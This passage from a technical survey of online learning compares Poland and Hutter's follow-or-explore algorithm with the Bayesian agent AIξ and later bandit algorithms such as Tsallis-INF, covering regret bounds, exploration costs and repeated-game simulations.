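FoE's protection reduces its ordinary performance far more, because its only feedback is the loss of the expert it follows. The table gives rough figures for the same two experts, with equal weights, one-round blocks and an exploration rate of t^(−1/4).

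| Rounds | Rounds spent exploring | Share | Points lost by exploring the worse expert | Points lost through noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,240 | 11% | 560 | 65 |
| 1 million | 42,000 | 4% | 10,500 | 80 |
| 100 million | 1.3 million | 1.3% | 333,000 | 80 |

The total loss from the noise levels off. In round t the worse expert is about t/2 points behind, so FPL follows it with probability ½e^(−t^(1/4)/2), and these probabilities have a finite sum. The loss from exploration grows without limit, because FoE still gives half of its explorations to the worse expert after millions of rounds. It takes about 316 million rounds for exploration to fall below 1% of all rounds played.

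Poland and Hutter became more critical of FoE during 2005. In the January version of their work, they called its exploration rate "quite high" and left open whether the algorithm might still be useful in practice. By July, they believed it would learn too slowly in most cases and called it "too defensive". Their example was a learner that already knows which of two experts is good but keeps trying the bad one. They find this acceptable only if all the experts are good, since exploration then does little harm.

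In a reactive game, exploration can lower the learner's reward even after it ends. If FoE has learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and then tries "always defect" for a block, the opponent starts the next block by retaliating.

### The price of a long program

FoE's long list of experts also hurts its performance, because most experts enter very late. With growing blocks, an expert of weight w enters in block w^(−16). After 20,000 blocks, only an expert with a weight above 0.53 would have entered, so at most one expert could be active. Even if FoE had played a round every nanosecond since the Big Bang, no program longer than five bits would have entered yet.

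Poland and Hutter consider a moderately complex task for which a good strategy takes 500 bits to write down. The strategy's weight w is 2^(−500), or about 3 × 10^(−151), which they call indistinguishable from zero in practice. The fixed term in FoE's regret bound, w^(−22), is then about 10^3311.

A Bayesian predictor handles the same program much more easily. If the true environment has weight w in its class, its average regret after t rounds of a passive problem is at most

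2√(ln(1/w)/t),

according to a bound in Poland and Hutter's paper on matrix games. Here regret means the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the environment. The weight appears inside a logarithm, so doubling the length of the program only doubles the number of rounds needed. With bandit feedback, the bounds contain a power of 1/w instead, and each additional bit multiplies the number of rounds.

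| Length of program | Bayesian prediction: rounds until the bound falls to 0.1 | Bandit feedback: rounds needed to find the best of 2ᴸ unrelated experts | FoE: block in which the program enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 2,800 | 10⁵ | 10^48 |
| 100 bits | 28,000 | 10^32 | 10^482 |
| 500 bits | 139,000 | 10^152 | 10^2408 |

The third column gives a lower bound for bandit learners, without its constant factor. The Bayesian figures assume the true environment is in the class, but experts algorithms with full feedback have bounds that depend on ln(1/w) without this assumption. The exponential penalty therefore comes from bandit feedback rather than from randomising. The learner has to use bandit feedback because its opponents react to what it does.

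### Which costs are unavoidable

Peter Auer and colleagues proved that, with bandit feedback and n equally weighted experts, the worst-case regret of any learner grows at least like √n. To see why, suppose that n − 1 experts lose half of their rounds at random, and one hidden expert loses less often by a small margin ε. Detecting that margin takes about 1/ε² trials of an expert, so testing all n experts takes about n/ε² rounds. If the game has fewer rounds, T, than that, the learner probably misses the good expert and has a regret of about εT. With ε = √(n/T), the regret is about √(nT). When n is 2^500, no realistic game is long enough to try each expert even once.

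FoE is far from this limit. Its bound for a finite list of n experts grows like n², which is 256 for 16 experts, while √n is only 4. Poland's later analysis of the same kind of learner reduces the n² factor to about n^(2/3).

A second lower bound applies because FoE learns only from its explorations. This makes it a "label-efficient" learner, one that sees the losses only in a few rounds it selects. If it explores m times in T rounds, it may lose up to m points by exploring. With m observations it can't reliably distinguish experts whose losses differ by less than about 1/√m per round, so it may also lose about T/√m by following the wrong one. The two amounts are equal when m = T^(2/3), and the regret is then also of order T^(2/3). Poland and Hutter take this lower bound from work by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, and note that FoE can come arbitrarily close to it with other settings.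 They leave open whether any lower bound is tight in both T and the expert's weight.

The T^(2/3) rate comes from FoE's simple design. A learner that also uses the losses from its "follow" rounds can have regret of order √T, as Poland showed for finite lists. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

The dependence on n can also be avoided when the experts choose among only a few actions. Meng and colleagues cite a lower bound on regret of order √(KT ln N/ln K) for N experts and K actions, and Exp4 almost matches it with √(KT ln N). With 2^500 programs as experts and two actions, Exp4's regret per round would fall to 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds, ignoring a constant factor. However, it would have to run all the programs in every round.

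Meng and colleagues' own algorithm, BEES, has a parameter α that controls this exchange of playing time for computation. If the best expert is at position i* on the list, the regret is of order

(i*)^(1/α) K + √(αKT),

apart from logarithmic factors. With α = 1, the first term for a 500-bit program is about 2^501. With α = 50 it is only about 2,000, and the second term is just seven times larger than before. The number of experts that BEES consults, however, then grows like the 50th power of the length of an epoch. The computing time over the whole game grows roughly like T^(α+1), or T^51. These results also assume an oblivious adversary, so they do not show that a defensive learner could make the same exchange.

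### Two universal learners in five games

The theorems give only upper and lower bounds, and a learner may do much better than its bound. Poland and Hutter therefore had FoE and the Bayesian agent AIξ play five repeated games against fixed strategies, each other and copies of themselves.

Neither learner used a universal class, which would have taken too much computation. FoE had the 16 lookup tables as experts. AIξ averaged over all opponents whose next move depends only on the previous round, and it planned up to eight rounds ahead. Matches with FoE lasted 20,000 rounds, and AIξ's own matches usually lasted 100. If a player randomised, Poland and Hutter repeated the match ten times and usually reported the average.

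Most of these matches used a faster variant of FoE, which learned from every block by estimating the probability with which it had picked the expert. The length of its blocks grew like t^0.24, so a match of 20,000 rounds has about 3,760 blocks, and the last is seven rounds long. If the variant explored at the usual rate, it explored in about 640 blocks, or 16% of the rounds.

Three of the games have the same structure but different rewards for the learner.

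| Game | Both defect | Only the learner defects | Only the learner cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Chicken | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or chase rabbits alone. Cooperating is best for both, but a hunter who cooperates alone gets nothing. In Chicken, two co-authors each hope that the other will write the paper. Each does best as the "dominant defector", who defects while the other cooperates. Taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5.

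The fourth game is Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple wants to spend the evening together but each prefers a different place. Each earns 4 for meeting at their own favourite place, 2 for meeting at the other's, and nothing if they fail to meet. The fifth is Matching Pennies.

Several of the fixed opponents require patience. "Three-tit-for-tat" cooperates only after the learner has cooperated three times in a row. A stubborn opponent in Chicken yields only after the learner has defected three times in a row, and the stubborn partner in Battle of the Sexes behaves similarly.

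| Game and opponent | AIξ | FoE |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat | Soon cooperates | Cooperates, but learns much more slowly |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, three-tit-for-tat | Does not learn to cooperate | Cooperates |
| Stag Hunt, two-tit-for-tat | Cooperates only if it plans nine rounds ahead | Cooperates |
| Stag Hunt, three-tit-for-tat | Does not learn to cooperate | Cooperates |
| Chicken, stubborn opponent | Gives way | Becomes the dominant defector |
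| Battle of the Sexes, stubborn partner | Gives way | Gets its preferred place |
| Matching Pennies, alternating opponent | Exploits it | Exploits it |

AIξ usually needs only a few exploratory moves, while FoE needs thousands of rounds. The original FoE, which learns only from exploration, is even slower. In Stag Hunt, it needed 100,000 rounds to reach the average performance that the faster variant reached in 20,000, and its results had twice the variance.

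Forced exploration lowers FoE's ordinary performance, but it also explains FoE's success against patient opponents. FoE tries a cooperative expert for a whole block even when all its past observations suggest that cooperation will fail. AIξ tries something only if it expects the attempt to increase its total reward. Suppose AIξ has cooperated twice after the opponent defected, and the opponent defected again each time. By Laplace's rule, AIξ estimates the chance that a third attempt will work at (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or one quarter. To justify a long run of cooperation, it has to look far enough ahead for the later rewards to outweigh this low probability. According to Poland and Hutter, the planning required grows exponentially with the length of the run.

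AIξ already had some help with exploration, because Poland and Hutter made it consider a reward of 16 possible for any outcome it had not yet seen. It did not know the rewards in advance, and no actual reward exceeded 4. Without this assumption, it would have needed a much deeper search to explore.

When the two learners played each other, learning quickly usually helped more than being patient. In Chicken, FoE begins by playing almost at random. In most matches, AIξ therefore quickly learned to defect, and FoE then learned that cooperating was its best reply. In the rest, FoE happened to defect often enough at the start that AIξ gave way. AIξ always dominated FoE in Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they tended to learn mutual defection, and in Stag Hunt they learned to cooperate in almost half of the matches.

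A slow learner can therefore lose the better role in the game as well as some points at the beginning. When both players learn, the faster one takes the better role and the slower one adapts to it. In Chicken, the better role earns about 4 points a round and the other about 1. But the result reverses against a stubborn opponent with a fixed rule, because AIξ gives way too early. Poland and Hutter concluded from such matches that a universally optimal balance between exploring and exploiting may not exist.

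Matching Pennies shows how the defence helps. When two identical AIξ agents played each other, both made the same move in every round, so the player trying to match the coins always won, even though the loser was a universal learner with a strong optimality theorem. When Poland and Hutter broke the symmetry, both agents learned to alternate. FoE's matches against AIξ were balanced in the long run, although AIξ exploited FoE a little at the beginning.

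These simulations don't isolate the effect of being defensive on performance. AIξ builds a model of its opponent, so it can learn something about every plan from one observation, while FoE learns about its experts one at a time. Part of the difference in speed would remain even if FoE needed no defence against its opponents.

### A later comparison of 25 algorithms

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger test, which compared 25 algorithms in repeated games with two players and two moves each. The games covered the 144 different ways two players can rank the four outcomes, and every algorithm played the others in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. One of the algorithms was the method of de Farias and Megiddo, which uses forced exploration and trials of several rounds, much as FoE does.

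They ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff and a worst-case score, which compares an algorithm with the others in the match-ups where it does worst. The table shows a selection of the results, with 1 as the best rank. EEE is de Farias and Megiddo's method, and "simple" marks a version with a less sophisticated set of experts.

| Algorithm | Average payoff: rank after 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds | Worst case: rank after 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds | Mean rank on all measures |
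|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 13, 20 | 4.8 |
| EEE | 11, 8, 7 | 9, 4, 2 | 9.1 |
| EEE, simple | 20, 15, 11 | 20, 10, 9 | 15.7 |
| EXP3 | 19, 23, 11 | 16, 23, 6 | 17.2 |
| EXP3, simple | 21, 24, 16 | 21, 24, 13 | 20.9 |
| Random play | 24, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25 | 24.4 |

EEE's results fit the theory well. It was mediocre in short matches but improved in longer ones, and after 50,000 rounds only S++ had a better worst-case score. Six other algorithms still had higher average payoffs. EXP3, which minimises ordinary regret, did badly in short matches, and Crandall and colleagues report that regret-minimising algorithms generally performed poorly. Bully, by contrast with EEE, had high average payoffs, but its worst-case score got worse in longer matches.

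S++ also chooses among experts, but it considers only those that could in principle earn at least its aspiration level, a running average of its past payoffs. It follows one of them for several rounds and then updates the level. It therefore tends to experiment little when its payoffs meet that level.

The preprint of *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) reports that this difference matters even when the experts are the same. With an equally rich set of experts, the usual selection rules, including those of EEE and EXP3, succeeded in far fewer combinations of game and partner. Once both sides had established cooperation, S# (a version of S++ that can also exchange messages) rarely departed from it. A learner with forced exploration departs from it regularly and may have to restore its partner's cooperation each time.

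The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, and FoE was not among the 25 algorithms. The partners were published algorithms, none built to exploit a particular learner. S++ did better than EEE against this population, but the tournament doesn't show how S++ would do against an opponent who had studied its code.

### Algorithms for friendly and hostile problems

A learner would like to pay for a defence only when it meets an adversary. Since 2012 researchers have developed bandit algorithms that come close to this, known as "best of both worlds" algorithms. (Müller and colleagues use the phrase for a different pair of goals, playing safe and exploiting weak opponents.)

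The friendly case is the stochastic bandit problem, in which the losses of each option, or arm, are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If the second-best arm loses Δ more per round on average than the best one, a learner can keep its regret over T rounds at about (ln T)/Δ for each inferior arm. UCB1, a standard algorithm for this case, picks the arm with the lowest plausible average loss given the results so far. It is deterministic, so an adversary can predict its choices and exploit them. EXP3 randomises its choices, but its regret guarantee is of order √T even in the friendly case. For a million rounds, ln T is about 14 and √T is 1,000.

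Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins presented the first algorithm with guarantees for both stochastic and adversarial losses in 2012. It starts by treating the losses as stochastic and gradually tries arms that appear worse less often, while testing whether the losses still look like draws from fixed distributions. If a test fails, it switches to a version of EXP3 for the rest of the game. Its regret is of order (ln T)² in the stochastic case and √T in the adversarial case, apart from logarithmic factors in T and factors that depend on the arms.

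In 2016 Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang reduced (ln T)² to ln T, but only for pseudo-regret, a weaker measure than expected regret. Pseudo-regret compares the learner's expected loss with that of the arm whose expected loss is lowest. Expected regret uses the best arm for each possible outcome of the game. The two are equal if the adversary fixes all the losses in advance. Against an adaptive adversary, the best arm may depend on the learner's random choices, and expected regret can be much larger.

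Auer and Chiang also proved that this weakening is necessary. No algorithm with pseudo-regret of order ln T in the stochastic case can keep its expected regret near √T against every adaptive adversary. Roughly, such a learner can try the worse arm only a fixed number of times between round t and round 2t, however large t is. An adaptive adversary can improve that arm during these rounds and withdraw the improvement if the learner's trials begin to reveal it. There is a fair chance that the few trials reveal nothing, and the learner then misses a good arm for a large part of the game. Bubeck and Slivkins's algorithm avoids this problem by trying the worse arm more often, which raises its regret in the stochastic case to (ln T)².

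The stricter guarantee against adaptive adversaries therefore requires some loss of ordinary performance. But the difference between ln T and (ln T)² is tiny compared with the amount FoE explores. Over a million rounds, (ln T)² is about 190, while FoE explores 42,000 times.

### Exploring only as much as necessary

Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin found a simpler solution, Tsallis-INF, which runs no tests and never switches between modes. It picks arm i with probability

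pᵢ = 4 / (η(L̂ᵢ − x))²,

where L̂ᵢ is the arm's estimated total loss, η is a learning rate of order 1/√t, and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a trailing arm thus falls with the square of its deficit, whereas in Hedge and FPL it falls exponentially.

With η = 2/√t and an arm that loses Δ more per round, the deficit is about Δt, and the probability becomes roughly 1/(Δ²t). Each such choice costs Δ, so the total cost over T rounds is about

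Σ 1/(Δt) ≈ (ln T)/Δ.

This is the best possible order for a stochastic problem, and the algorithm achieves it without knowing Δ. It explores a clearly bad arm rarely and a nearly equal one often, while FoE explores both at the same fixed rate. If its estimates were exact, Tsallis-INF would lose about 20 points in a million rounds with the two experts from the beginning of the section, compared with more than 10,000 for FoE. Errors in real estimates increase the loss, but the proof shows that it still grows only like ln T. In the adversarial case, the pseudo-regret is of order √(KT) for K arms, which is also the best possible.

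Tsallis-INF has guarantees for problems between the two extremes as well. Suppose an adversary may alter otherwise stochastic losses by a total of C points. With two arms, the regret is at most of order

(ln T)/Δ + √(C(ln T)/Δ).

For a million rounds and Δ = 0.5, the first term is 28. The second term is 53 if C is 100 and 530 if C is 10,000, so the performance lost to the defence rises gradually with the amount of interference.

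Junya Honda, Shinji Ito and Taira Tsuchiya proved in 2023 that FPL can achieve the same combination if its noise has a heavier tail. They use noise from a Fréchet distribution, which exceeds a large number x with probability about 1/x², compared with e^(−x) for FoE's exponential noise. FPL then chooses a trailing arm about as often as Tsallis-INF does, so it needs no separate exploration. To estimate the probability of its choice, it can redraw the noise until the same arm wins again and count the draws. With K arms, this takes an average of K draws per round if the number of draws is not capped, far fewer than the millions in Poland's method.

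The forced exploration that Poland and Hutter regarded as too defensive is therefore unnecessary for a finite list of experts that each keep control for one round. In 2023, Christoph Dann, Chen-Yu Wei and Julian Zimmert extended the approach with a general method for converting algorithms with only worst-case guarantees. The method covers contextual bandits and finite-state Markov decision processes, among other problems.

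Reactive opponents are harder to include because the learner has to stay with an expert for some time to see how they respond. The closest results concern switching costs. In 2021, Chloé Rouyer, Yevgeny Seldin and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi adapted Tsallis-INF to switching costs by making it play in blocks of increasing length. Its regret is of order T^(2/3) in the adversarial case, which is unavoidable, and T^(1/3)/Δ in the stochastic case. In 2022, Idan Amir and colleagues improved the stochastic rate to (ln T)/Δ², up to constant factors. With Δ = 0.5 and a million rounds, these expressions give 10,000 for the adversarial case, 200 for the original stochastic rate and 55 for the improved one.

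A switching cost is the simplest kind of reaction because it lasts only one round and is the same whichever arms the learner switches between. Against an opponent with a longer, unknown memory, the learner still has to try experts for longer and longer periods, including experts that have done badly so far.
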